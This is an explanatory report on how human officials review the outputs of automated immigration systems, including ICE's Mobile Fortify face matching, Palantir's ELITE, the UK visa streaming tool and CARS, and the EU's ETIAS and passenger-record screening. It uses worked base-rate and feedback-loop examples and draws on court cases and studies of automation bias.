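Suppose officers scan 1,000 people, of whom 300 have a photo in the gallery. At the high threshold, the software finds 270 of the 300. It also returns at least one match to somebody else for about 67 of the other 700. At the medium threshold, it does so for practically all 700.

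For those 700 people, every match is wrong, however good the software is. Elena, a hypothetical US citizen who has never had a passport or crossed a border, could be one of them. ICE has not published a threshold or a false match rate for Mobile Fortify, so nobody outside the agency can estimate how often the software would match someone like her to a stranger.

### Matching at airports

Mobile Fortify uses the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP built to match people entering and leaving the country. For a departing flight, CBP assembles a small gallery of the booked passengers' passport and visa photos. If the gallery has 300 photos and the false match rate is one in 10 million per photo, the expected number of false candidates is about one for every 33,000 passengers checked.

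The passenger also arrives with a name, a booking and a passport. If the software finds no match, a person checks the passport by hand, which takes a minute or two. CBP limited how long it kept the photos, and US citizens could decline the scan if documents could establish who they were. Illinois and Chicago argue in a lawsuit that DHS abandoned these limits when it began using the technology on the street, as Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* reports.

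At an airport, an impostor who resembles the passport holder may get past both the face match and the officer. But a failed match there only starts an inquiry, and the officer has evidence to conduct it with, so CBP can set a high threshold. On the street, a high threshold makes ICE fail to identify some people it is looking for, but lowering it could lead to the arrest of people like Elena.

### What Mobile Fortify does

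In a leaked email, ICE told its deportation officers to use its facial recognition app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarises the email and a DHS privacy document that sets out the steps. An officer photographs the person, and the app sends the photo to CBP's service. If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints, which the app compares with IDENT, the US government's largest biometric database. Officers may use the app on anyone, including US citizens, and nobody can decline.

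A match brings up details such as the person's name, nationality and any deportation order, according to Reason's *Don't Want ICE To Scan Your Face?* (2025). DHS keeps the photo for 15 years. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes a line from the documents that applies the same period to "non-match photographs" of citizens.

Fingerprints identify people far more reliably than a phone photo of a face, but the document provides for them only when the face search finds nothing. If the search returns a false match, the officer has no prompt to take the fingerprints that could refute it. She could still take them later at an ICE office, but only after making the arrest.

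Officers also have to decide what to do when the match conflicts with the person's documents. ICE has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. (That is what ICE told lawmakers. Its written instructions to officers may be more careful.)

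ICE has some reason to trust a face match over a birth certificate. A certificate has no photo, so someone could be carrying another person's, and a correct match would expose that. But the software may have found the wrong person, and the certificate is one of the few things that could show this. An officer who discounts the certificate because of the app is using the match to dismiss evidence that the match is wrong. Even a correct match can lead to an outdated record, for example if the person has since become a citizen.

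DHS's inventory lists only possible matches as the app's output. A 2023 DHS directive barred officials from taking enforcement action based on a face match alone. DHS has since rescinded that directive, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group.

### Two scans in Oregon

The best-documented misidentification comes from Woodburn, Oregon, where ICE arrested a woman called M-J-M-A- in court papers on October 30, 2025. Officers were watching an apartment complex that one of them had described as "target rich". They saw a man get into a white van, checked the number plate and found that the registered owner was on a target list. They then followed the van without confirming who was driving. After the stop, an officer photographed M-J-M-A- and ran her face through Mobile Fortify.

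The app's first search returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not", according to the judge's opinion quoted in Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. A second search returned someone else, so the officer could tell that at least one match was wrong without knowing who the woman was. Both names were wrong, according to 404 Media's report of an official's testimony, apparently about the same arrest. ICE took the woman to a detention centre in Washington State that day and released her within a few days, after her lawyers went to court.

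Scanning someone twice is an easy way to catch some mistakes. If the two scans return different names, at least one is wrong. Getting the same name twice proves little, though, since a close lookalike in the gallery could come first both times.

The officer here doubted the match, so he was not showing automation bias, but his doubt did not lead him to release the person. The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, observed that nothing short of fingerprinting would have given certainty. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which leaves officers little reason to let someone go when a match is uncertain.

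By February 2026 ICE had used the app about 100,000 times in the field, according to WIRED reporting that the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises. One well-documented mistake, which became public because a judge ordered officers to testify, is weak evidence of the true error rate. If one scan in 1,000 produced a wrong name that officers acted on, this would have happened to about 100 people by then, and most of them would not have had a lawyer who could question the officer under oath.

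### The lawsuits in late 2026

In M-J-M-A-'s case, Judge Kasubhai barred ICE from making warrantless arrests in Oregon unless the officer first finds probable cause that the person is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. The government appealed in April 2026, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, and Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* lists the case as active in November. The order covers the decision to arrest, whether or not the face match is correct. It also requires ICE to document the facts of each warrantless arrest, so lawyers may learn more about how officers use the app.

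Illinois and Chicago challenged the scanning directly in a January 2026 complaint. It describes agents stopping two teenagers on bikes near a high school. One said that he was 16 and a citizen but did not have his school ID with him. An agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", and the colleague pointed a phone at the boy's face, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had filed it too late and had not established standing (a sufficient injury of their own to sue over), according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026). These grounds do not settle whether the scans were lawful, and the plaintiffs have until February 1 to file again.

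EPIC and three citizens sued in July 2026 over DHS's records on people who watch and film its agents. One of the citizens, Nicole Cleland, says that a Border Patrol agent approached her and said he had "facial recognition". The plaintiffs mainly argue that federal law forbids agencies to keep files on people for exercising their right to free speech. An accurate match would strengthen that complaint, since it would let DHS attach the record to the right person.

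The most relevant ruling comes from an ordinary police case. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested for check fraud, allegedly based only on a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Chad Meredith let his lawsuit proceed on November 6, 2026, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on nothing more than "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the police department's own policy already treated matches as leads only. The ruling doesn't bind immigration officers elsewhere, but lawyers for people in Elena's position will surely cite it.

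### Comparing the two faces

A corroborated match needs a second piece of evidence, and the easiest to get is the officer's own visual check. But people are much worse at comparing two photos of a stranger than two photos of someone they know. Most people assume they would notice if the photo showed somebody else, usually because they are thinking of familiar faces.

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp, Jenkins and colleagues had Australian passport officers compare a photo with a person standing in front of them. When the photo showed someone else, the officers accepted it 14 percent of the time. They did no better than students in a second test, and no better than the general population on a standard face-matching test. Some officers were very accurate, but neither length of service nor training predicted which ones.

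A gallery search makes the task even harder because it returns the most similar faces among millions, so even the wrong ones look like the person being searched for. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn, Schmid and Kemp tested how accurately people checked lists of candidates from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60 percent of those for children. Passport officers who used the system every day performed about as well as students. Specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points.

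The participants in those studies did not see a computer's verdict on each pair. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) added one in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, which DHS funded. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar the two faces in each pair were. Some volunteers also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told it was an earlier decision by a computer or by a human. The labels moved the ratings by a full step on the scale. The supposed source of the label made no difference, as in the Dutch experiment on judging teachers, although the volunteers trusted human identification less.

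The volunteers were still looking at the faces, and could tell same from different just as well with the labels as without. What changed was how much similarity they required before they called two faces the same. Psychologists separate the two with a pair of formulas:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of true pairs that an officer accepts, the false alarm rate is the share of false pairs she accepts, and z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. An officer who accepts 84 percent of true pairs and 16 percent of false ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. If the word "match" lowers her criterion by half a unit, she accepts 93 percent of true pairs and 31 percent of false ones, while her sensitivity stays at 2.

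If this reviewer checked the 67 people who got a stranger's name in the earlier example, she would confirm about 11 of the false matches without the label and about 21 with it. She would do worse with real lookalikes. An officer using a search app is always in the same position as a reviewer who sees the label, because she only has a photo to compare when the software has already reported a match.

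It can be reasonable for an officer to confirm a match on weaker resemblance when the software is usually right. But the officer's agreement then depends partly on the software's result, so a supervisor who treats the match and the confirmation as two separate pieces of evidence is counting some of the same evidence twice.

Later experiments also found weaknesses in the human check. Carragher and Hancock (2023), in *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*, ran five experiments with a simulated system that was right more than 90 percent of the time. People did better with the system's help than on their own, but consistently worse than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its mistakes, even when the researchers placed those mistakes on pairs that most people find easy.

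### Trained examiners

Specialists compare faces more accurately than untrained people. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates, Hu and colleagues (2018) gave 20 difficult pairs of photos to several groups. Each participant's score measured how reliably they rated pairs showing the same person above pairs showing different people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median forensic examiner scored 0.93 and the median student 0.68. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave better results than averaging two examiners' ratings. The examiners had made their ratings without seeing the algorithm's, so each could catch the other's errors. EU law requires a second reviewer for some biometric identifications, and that reviewer would need the same independence to be of much use.

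The examiners also had three months and their usual tools, while an officer at the roadside has a phone and perhaps a minute. A short course is unlikely to make up for that difference. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler et al., 2019) found that professional courses lasting an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, though 93 percent of trainees believed they had improved. A three-day course produced small and inconsistent gains. So even if ICE had finished training its officers before they started using Mobile Fortify, they might not have become much better at checking a face match.

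### Where an independent check is possible

An officer can properly check a face match when she has evidence that did not come from the face search and her agency allows her to rely on that evidence.

| Setting | Evidence apart from the match | Can it show that the match is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Passport, booking, answers to questions | Yes |
| ICE office | Fingerprints | Yes, if the matched person's prints are on file |
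| Passport fraud unit | Application file, trained examiners, time | Usually, if examiners decide before seeing the software's answer |
| Street, person has documents | Licence, birth certificate, a call to a relative | Yes, but only if officers may trust it over the app |
| Street, no documents | The person's own account and a look at two faces | Rarely |

The 16-year-old in Illinois was in the last row, as is any citizen who goes out without proof of citizenship. The law does not require citizens to carry it. A call to the boy's school could have put him in the row above.

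Some local police officers may have even less information to check a match against. CBP made a version of the app for police forces that work with ICE, and it reportedly gives officers no details about the person, so they have no name to ask about or photo to compare. After the scan, it directs them either to release the person or to contact ICE, according to Just Futures Law (2026), a legal organisation. It is not clear which forces have used this version, and Google's app store no longer offers it. But a privacy document reported in June 2026 describes a similar tool that ICE could make available to more than 1,000 state and local agencies.

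## How automated selection decides which cases a person sees

An officer with a face match knows there is something to check, but the choice of which person, file or street she looks at comes earlier. Immigration agencies often leave much of that choice to software, and reviewing only the cases it selected does not show whether it wrongly left others out.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 visa holders have broken their visa conditions. Software selects 100 people for review, including 30 of the 50. A reviewer who judges every case correctly will clear the other 70, but she cannot find the remaining 20 violators because she never sees their files.

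She also can't tell whether the software picks some groups too often. If 60 of her 100 files belong to Brazilians, that could be reasonable or very unfair, depending on how many of the 1,000 are Brazilian and how many of those broke the rules. To find out, she would need to see the files the software didn't select, whereas the students in Skitka's experiment could have checked the gauges in front of them. In IPIC, a manager's filters can determine the mix of nationalities before a caseworker opens her first case.

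### Palantir's map for ICE

ICE has used ELITE, a tool made by the data company Palantir, since June 2025. According to DHS, commercial language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, and officers decide which of the resulting leads they can act on and share those with other offices. DHS says ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format), so it does not classify the tool as high-impact.

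In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described a tool of the same name. According to internal ICE material, the tool fills a map with potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department. 404 Media later published a version of the user guide.

The two accounts may describe different parts of the same product. DHS wrote its entry for an AI inventory, and the language models may only extract addresses while ordinary software draws the map. But the entry's claim covers all of ELITE's outputs, which include maps and dossiers as well as addresses.

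An officer can easily open the warrant and check whether the model copied an address correctly. But to notice an address the model missed, she would have to read the whole record, and ICE bought the tool to spare her that work.

The confidence score is also easy to misread, because it rates an address and not whether there is reason to arrest the person who lives there. In the Oregon lawsuit over M-J-M-A-'s arrest, officers testified that ELITE plots people with an "immigration nexus". According to Biometric Update, this could mean little more than some past contact with the immigration authorities, and could cover people who immigrated lawfully and later became citizens. Someone who naturalised ten years ago and never moved could therefore have a high score. The judge also highlighted testimony from people who use ELITE that its leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate", though this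 was an impression and not a measured error rate.

### Choosing a place instead of a person

An ICE official testified in the same case that officers sometimes use ELITE to see how densely people are clustered in a location, and that they go where there are more people. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Repression as a service* pairs this testimony with Palantir's warning that the software is "not for mass prioritization of locations". Palantir may well have meant the warning, but a map with a dot for every potential target makes it easy to look for the most crowded areas.

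*From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) states that ICE uses ELITE to identify "target rich" areas. The phrase comes from the Woodburn operation, where an officer used it in a group chat to mean that several vehicles at an apartment complex had owners with some link to crime or to the immigration system. It is not an ELITE category. The officer's team had received the location as "intelligence" from ICE's Portland office, and ELITE may or may not have picked it out. The judge concluded that officers had targeted Woodburn and similar towns because many farm workers lived there. If so, officers chose the towns themselves, and ELITE at most helped them choose buildings there.

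Searching by density changes what an officer has to review. Suppose 400 adults live in a complex and ELITE shows 60 of them. Of those 60, 40 still live there, and ICE could lawfully deport 15. An officer who looks up all 60 can discard the 45 bad leads. But an officer who parks outside and stops whoever comes out is no longer checking leads at all. Only about one in 27 of the adults who walk past her is a resident whom ELITE correctly identified as deportable. (Others may be deportable without being on the map, but she has no information about them.)

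On June 24, 2026, the Oregon court certified a class of people arrested without a warrant, according to Inside Class Actions' *Class Certification Granted in ICE Warrantless Arrest Lawsuit* (2026). The class's claims concern whether ICE assessed each person before arresting them. Even if the plaintiffs win, ICE could probably keep choosing apartment complexes from a map, as long as its officers properly assessed each person they arrested there.

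Five ICE officials told Loftus (2026) that ELITE now comes as standard on deportation officers' phones (*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*). One officer said that new recruits get the app before clearing their background checks. A senior ICE official told a conference that Palantir's systems in effect give agents a list of 20 million people, according to 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*. Officers can't read 20 million files, so the filters and the map largely determine which people they consider.

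Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that the public still lacks precise information about ELITE's data sources, its accuracy, how ICE trains officers to use it, and what human review involves. Just Futures Law has sued ICE for records. A federal law on matching records between agencies might entitle people to verify their data before ICE acts on it, but whether the law covers ELITE is unclear.

### Alerts from border towers

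At the border, software selects what agents look at in real time. Surveillance towers made by the company Anduril alert agents to people. Froude quotes DHS as saying that the AI "merely alerts" agents to the kinds of things its makers trained it to find. Froude replies that agents cannot scan the whole border themselves, so the alerts dictate where the agency sends armed officers.

This is most convincing for land that only a tower watches. Elsewhere, agents presumably also have patrols, tracks and tips from residents, and Froude offers no data on how many dispatches begin with an alert. But "merely" is wrong, because an alert about one valley also gives agents a reason not to check the next one.

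Agents also learn about the towers' false alerts more often than about the people the towers miss. They find out that a cow set off an alert when they look at the image or drive there, but usually nobody finds out when a tower misses a group of people. Suppose engineers raise the detection threshold, which cuts false alerts from 50 a night to 10 but increases the number of people missed from 5 to 15. The agents would see only the drop in false alerts and would probably report that the towers had improved.

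### Red, amber and green visa applications

From 2015 to 2020 the UK Home Office sorted visa applications with software called the streaming tool. It rated each application red (high risk), amber (medium) or green (low), and an official then made the decision.

Nationality was one of the tool's criteria. The Home Office told the chief inspector of borders that ministers had authorised a list of nationalities that officials could lawfully subject to extra scrutiny. The tool combined this list with risk data from immigration intelligence staff and with features of the case that those staff had linked to a local risk. The Home Office would not publish the list, partly because doing so would upset relations with the countries on it.

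The chief inspector at the time, David Bolt, examined the tool in a report published in 2020. His inspectors interviewed and observed officials and looked at how often they granted visas. The inspectors were confident that officials did not refuse red applications automatically, according to EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency*. But Bolt wrote that it was "less clear" that officials were assessing all green applications on their individual merits. Officials had a number of decisions to make each day, there was little capacity for quality checks, and inspectors in Croydon were told that the grant rate was 99.5 percent.

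A 99.5 percent grant rate would be appropriate if the tool was good at identifying low-risk applicants. But an official who refuses one application in 200 gets very little practice at spotting applications that should be refused, and, as Parasuraman and Manzey found, people check an automated aid less when it has a good record. Most public criticism of the tool was about people it rated red. Bolt's finding concerns those who benefited from the same unfairness. An applicant from a favoured country might get a visa with hardly any scrutiny, while someone with similar documents from another country had to prove everything.

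Bolt recommended that the Home Office explain the tool publicly and set up auditable reviews of decisions under all three ratings. The Home Office marked the recommendation as accepted, but its response described no such reviews and declined to publish anything further about the method.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. They argued that it was irrational and discriminated by nationality, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). In a letter of August 3, 2020, the government promised to stop using the tool from August 7, "pending a redesign". Personnel Today reported that the redesign would look at unconscious bias and the use of nationality, though the government's lawyers said it did not accept the allegations.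 The campaigners called this the first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system in the UK, but because the government agreed to stop using the tool before a hearing, no judge ruled on whether it was lawful.

### The replacement

The Home Office replaced an interim system with the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), which sorts applications into "complex" and "non-complex". Tuckett (2026) reports in *An inspection of overstayers* that CARS marked 896,185 visitor applications as complex between January 2024 and June 2025, or 21.2 percent of the total. The Home Office maintains that CARS is not a decision-making tool. The inspectors agreed that it saves resources but found that "the routing does affect the level of scrutiny an application receives".

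Their figures for visitor visas show how:

| | Complex | Non-complex |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually decides | Executive officer | Administrative officer (a lower grade) |
| Initial course | 12 days | 5 days |
| Decisions expected per day | 22 to 35 | 35 to 80 |
| Minutes per decision in a 7.5-hour day | 13 to 20 | 6 to 13 |

Some of the junior officials who decide student visas felt that senior managers expected them to approve every application labelled non-complex. But they also told inspectors that they passed the ones that needed a closer look to more senior colleagues, so they did not treat the label as final. Officials who handled complex student applications did not treat that label as final either. They approved 68.8 percent of the 29,402 applications that CARS sent them between March 2024 and April 2025, and they ran no extra checks in 42.9 percent.

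To see what a selection process can miss, the inspectors also looked at 100 people on short-term visas whom the Home Office had later identified as overstayers. Officials had run no extra checks on 69 of them. Extra checks might not have stopped these people, and the sample included types of visa that CARS does not sort. The Home Office also leaves overstaying out of its risk profiles because it has no reliable record of who has left the country, so these cases could not have been much use in improving CARS.

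### Couples who fail

The Home Office also uses software to decide which couples to investigate for a sham marriage, one entered into only to get around immigration rules. Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* explains that the triage tool sorts couples who plan to marry into "pass" and "fail". Those who fail can face an intrusive investigation. Developers used machine learning on historical data to build the April 2019 version, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* (2021).

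The tool uses eight risk factors, only some of which are publicly known, such as the age gap between the partners and whether they have travelled together. Public Law Project, a legal charity, found that the Home Office was almost twice as likely to investigate a marriage involving an Albanian as one involving a Bangladeshi, the next highest nationality. openDemocracy adds that this happened even though the Home Office had agreed to keep a "human in the loop" to prevent systemic discrimination. A tribunal considering a request for information about the tool accepted that "there will be some indirect discrimination".

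An official who investigates one Albanian couple carefully and fairly cannot change that ratio. The ratio alone doesn't prove that the tool is wrong, because sham marriages might be more common among couples with an Albanian partner. Records of past investigations may not settle the question, because they depend on whom the Home Office chose to investigate.

### How sound reviews can feed a biased tool

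Suppose 1,000 couples from each of two countries, A and B, plan to marry, and 5 percent of the marriages in each group are shams. For some historical reason, officials investigate 80 percent of the couples from A and 20 percent of those from B. They catch every sham they investigate and never accuse a genuine couple.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sham marriages | 50 | 50 |
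| Couples investigated | 800 | 200 |
| Shams found | 40 | 10 |
| Recorded rate among all couples | 4% | 1% |
| Shams found per 100 investigations | 5 | 5 |

The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of couples investigated. A tool that learns from these records will rate couples from A as four times as risky, although the true risk is the same and every review was correct. The investigators' experience will seem to confirm these ratings, since four out of five shams they uncover involve country A. They have investigated 760 genuine couples from A, compared with 190 from B, and have missed 40 shams from B.

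Now suppose the Home Office shares out next year's 1,000 investigations in proportion to the recorded rates. Then

next year's ratio of A to B = this year's ratio × (true rate in A / true rate in B)

The true rates are equal, so the ratio stays at four to one every year, and nothing in the records will correct it. When the true rates differ slightly, the gap in investigations grows. If the rates were 5.5 percent for A and 5 percent for B, and officials began by investigating both groups equally, after ten rounds they would be investigating 72 percent of couples from A and 28 percent of those from B.

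The last row of the table avoids this problem by dividing the shams found by the number of investigations instead of by all couples, which gives 5 percent for both countries. This works if officials pick couples at random within each nationality. If they pick the most suspicious-looking ones, the 200 couples from B will be an unusually risky sample, and the two figures will not be comparable. The Home Office would then need to investigate some randomly chosen couples who had passed.

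Foxglove's director, Cori Crider, blamed "racist feedback loops" for the streaming tool's results. That may be right, but the Home Office published too little about the method for outsiders to confirm it. CARS is easier to assess because Tuckett names the two main datasets behind its risk profiles. One consists of refusals for false statements, false documents and undisclosed facts. Officials find more false documents when they verify more documents. If they verify more often on complex applications, the resulting refusals will support the profiles used to class those applications as complex.

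The other dataset consists of asylum claims by people who had already received a visa. It is much less prone to the loop because people can claim asylum however little scrutiny their visa application received, so a group that CARS treats as non-complex can still turn out to be risky. The data could even make a heavily scrutinised group look safer than it is, since officials will already have refused some of the applicants who were most likely to claim.

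## How the EU reviews hits from automated traveller screening

UK officials open even the visa applications that software labels low risk. The EU plans to automate more of the process with ETIAS, its screening system for visitors who don't need a visa. If the software finds nothing of concern, it will approve the application without any official seeing it. If it finds a possible concern, called a hit, an official has to check it.

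ETIAS is not operating in December 2026. The EU had planned to start it in the last quarter of the year, but in August Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay. Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) still found no launch date on October 17, and The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reports that the EU has promised to announce one several months ahead. Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026) attributes the delay to the Entry/Exit System, which records when travellers enter and leave. For now, the best evidence about how ETIAS reviewers might behave comes from a similar system that EU countries already use on air passengers.

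### One application, from form to decision

Suppose Lucía, a 24-year-old waitress from Colombia, wants to visit her sister in Madrid. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), she fills in an online form with her name, date and place of birth, sex, nationality, parents' first names, passport details, address, level of education and type of job. She also answers questions about past convictions, stays in war zones and orders to leave a country. The form doesn't ask how much money she has or whether she has booked a flight home.

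The software searches databases of the EU, its police agency Europol, and Interpol for stolen passports, entry bans, refused visas, past overstays and similar records. It also searches a watchlist of people the authorities suspect of terrorism or other serious crimes, or have reasonable grounds to believe will commit them.

Finally, the software applies the screening rules, which the regulation defines as "an algorithm enabling profiling". The ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, sets the risk indicators for these rules. Each indicator is a combination of age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, education and job group that is supposed to signal a security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk. An invented example is Colombians under 30 without a university degree.

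| Step | Who does it | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the application with databases, watchlist and screening rules | Software | No separate limit | Approval if there is no hit |
| Check that the hit fits the applicant | Central Unit | 12 hours | Approval if every hit is false |
| Consult any other country, or Europol, whose data caused the hit | That country or Europol | 60 hours | An opinion (silence counts as positive) |
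| Assess the applicant | National unit of one EU country | 96 hours from the application, including the steps above | Approve, refuse or ask for more information |

If a country's own data caused the hit, that country usually makes the decision. If no country supplied the data, as with a hit on the screening rules, the country the applicant will visit first decides, which for Lucía is Spain. An application also goes to a national unit if the applicant answers yes to a question about convictions, war zones or removal orders, even when the software finds nothing else.

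### What the official can check

A database hit is often easy to check. Lucía's name and date of birth might resemble those of a woman with an entry ban. Under what appears to be a later amendment, published by EU Monitor, a match on "all or some of the data" is enough for a hit, so mistaken matches like this could be common. The Central Unit can compare passport numbers, birthplaces and parents' names, and delete the hit if the record belongs to someone else.

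The national unit has to refuse Lucía if she really is the woman with the ban, or if her passport appears as stolen in the EU's own police database. In these cases a human confirms who the applicant is but has no discretion over the result.

The Central Unit's check is of little use against a bad profile because it tests only whether the applicant's details match the risk indicator. Lucía's details match because she is Colombian, under 30 and has no degree. The software has already made the same comparison, so unless it malfunctioned, the Central Unit will confirm practically every hit of this kind, including those from indicators that predict nothing.

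That leaves the national unit to judge whether Lucía herself is a risk. The regulation requires an individual assessment and forbids the unit from deciding automatically on the basis of a profiling hit. But her form contains little beyond the facts that caused the hit, so the Spanish official has to ask her for any information that could count against the profile, such as her employer's name. Lucía then has 10 days to reply, and the official has another 96 hours to decide. If serious doubts remain, the official can invite her to an interview, in person or by video.

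The official reviewing a watchlist hit may lack the authority to approve the application. If another country supplied the entry and gives a negative opinion, the country reviewing the application must refuse to issue an ordinary authorisation. It can go against a negative opinion from Europol, but it has to record why. An entry can consist of a single item, such as a phone number, a company's name or an IP address, so someone who shares an office with a suspect could cause a hit.

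### What reviewers did with air passengers

Airlines send booking records, called passenger name records (PNR), to a special unit in each EU country. Software compares the records with databases and with preset criteria meant to identify people involved in terrorism or serious crime. A 2016 EU directive requires staff to review every match individually "by non-automated means", as *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains.

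The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the law that applied this directive in Belgium. The EU Court of Justice upheld the directive in June 2022, but only on a narrow reading. In its judgment, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the court cited European Commission figures showing that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers concluded the software had been wrong about at least five out of every six people it identified.

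The passenger data show that officials can routinely reject a machine's output. The reviewers' rejection rate is not directly comparable with ICE's much lower override rates, because a match is only a reason to look closer, while the RCA often recommended a final decision.

The judges reasoned that because the software makes so many mistakes, the system is suitable for its purpose only if this human review works properly. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* notes that they also required each country to give its staff clear and objective criteria for verifying a match. The UK manuals for IPIC, by contrast, list the systems caseworkers should check but don't explain how to weigh what they find.

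The ruling also bars self-learning systems that could change the criteria, or their weights, without human involvement. If nobody can tell why the software flagged a passenger, the reviewer cannot check the reason and the passenger cannot challenge it in court. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* reads the ruling as excluding any use of AI to identify risk criteria, which goes somewhat further than the judges did. Under the ruling, an analyst could arguably still use a model to study old data and then write fixed criteria that a reviewer can read.

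How far this limit will constrain ETIAS is uncertain. The ruling interprets the air passenger directive, but the judges based it on fundamental rights that also protect ETIAS applicants. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, reports that eu-LISA, the agency that builds the EU's border databases, has said ETIAS may use AI but has not settled how. Statewatch adds that the EU's AI Act exempts information systems running before August 2, 2027 from its oversight rules until at least the end of 2030. If ETIAS starts before the 2027 date, the ruling will matter more because those rules will not yet apply.

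### The arithmetic for one million travellers

The software does not have to be bad for five in six of its matches to be wrong. Suppose that among one million travellers there are 1,000 whom the police have good reason to examine. The software picks out 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.45 percent of everyone else. (These figures are invented.) Then

correct hits = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

false hits = 999,000 × 0.0045 ≈ 4,500

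share of hits that are correct = 900 / (900 + 4,500) = 1 in 6

The software wrongly flags fewer than one in 200 ordinary travellers, but there are so many of them that they account for most of the hits.

A reviewer who understands this will expect to reject most hits. That expectation probably helped the passenger data units, because someone who rejects five out of six cases does not have to see each rejection as defiance. The units could also check many of their matches. For example, a reviewer who sees that two people with the same name have different dates of birth can clear the passenger with some confidence.

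But, as with ICE's overrides, the rate does not show whether the reviewers rejected the right people. Suppose two teams each receive the 5,400 hits from the example. Team A judges every case correctly, and Team B discards five out of six at random.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits discarded | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Hits confirmed | 900 | 900 |
| Confirmed hits that are correct | 900 | 150 |
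| Ordinary travellers confirmed as risks | 0 | 750 |
| People of real interest discarded | 0 | 750 |

Both teams would report the rejection rate that the judges cited, because that rate counts a match as wrong whenever a reviewer decides it is. Nobody seriously thinks the real units discarded hits at random. But to find out how often their reviewers were right, someone would have to follow up the passengers they confirmed and have a second person review a sample of those they cleared, without knowing the first reviewer's decision. Even that would not find the 100 people the software missed.

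The figure also combines matches against databases with matches against preset criteria. If most of the rejected matches were near misses on a name, they are good evidence of how officials will treat the woman with Lucía's name, but weak evidence of how they will treat a match between Lucía and a profile that describes her perfectly.

### Four days to decide

The main worry about the national units is that officials who are short of time will defer to hits. The time limits make this plausible. If the Central Unit takes its full 12 hours and another country then takes 60 to give its opinion, only 24 of the 96 hours remain. Weekends count, so if Lucía applies at six on Friday evening, Spain must respond by six on Tuesday evening. The regulation requires the Central Unit, but not the national units, to work around the clock, so a national office that closes at weekends would have two working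 days. The official can gain time by asking Lucía for more information, though someone with a long queue may not want the extra work.

Refusing may also seem safer because a needless refusal is much harder to detect than a mistaken approval. Detaining someone seems safer at ICE for the same reason.

The regulation does remove one incentive to defer. Officials have to record their reasons whether they approve or refuse, unlike caseworkers using IPIC, who only have to explain rejecting the tool's recommendation. The exception is a refusal that follows another country's negative opinion, but that country must give reasons for its opinion. When officials doubt that there are sufficient grounds to refuse, they can also approve the trip and attach a flag that recommends a closer check at the border, where a guard can question the traveller in person. This is better for Lucía than a refusal, although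 officials could overuse the flag and subject everyone who fits a profile to questioning.

A refused applicant can appeal, and an independent fundamental rights guidance board monitors the system as a whole. Its members come from Frontex's fundamental rights office and advisory forum, two EU data protection bodies and the EU's rights agency. According to Statewatch, the board has warned that nationality and place of residence can stand in for race. It gave the example of Detroit, where about 80 percent of residents are Black, so an indicator that names the city could discriminate without mentioning race. The regulation forbids indicators based on information that reveals race but expressly allows nationality and city.

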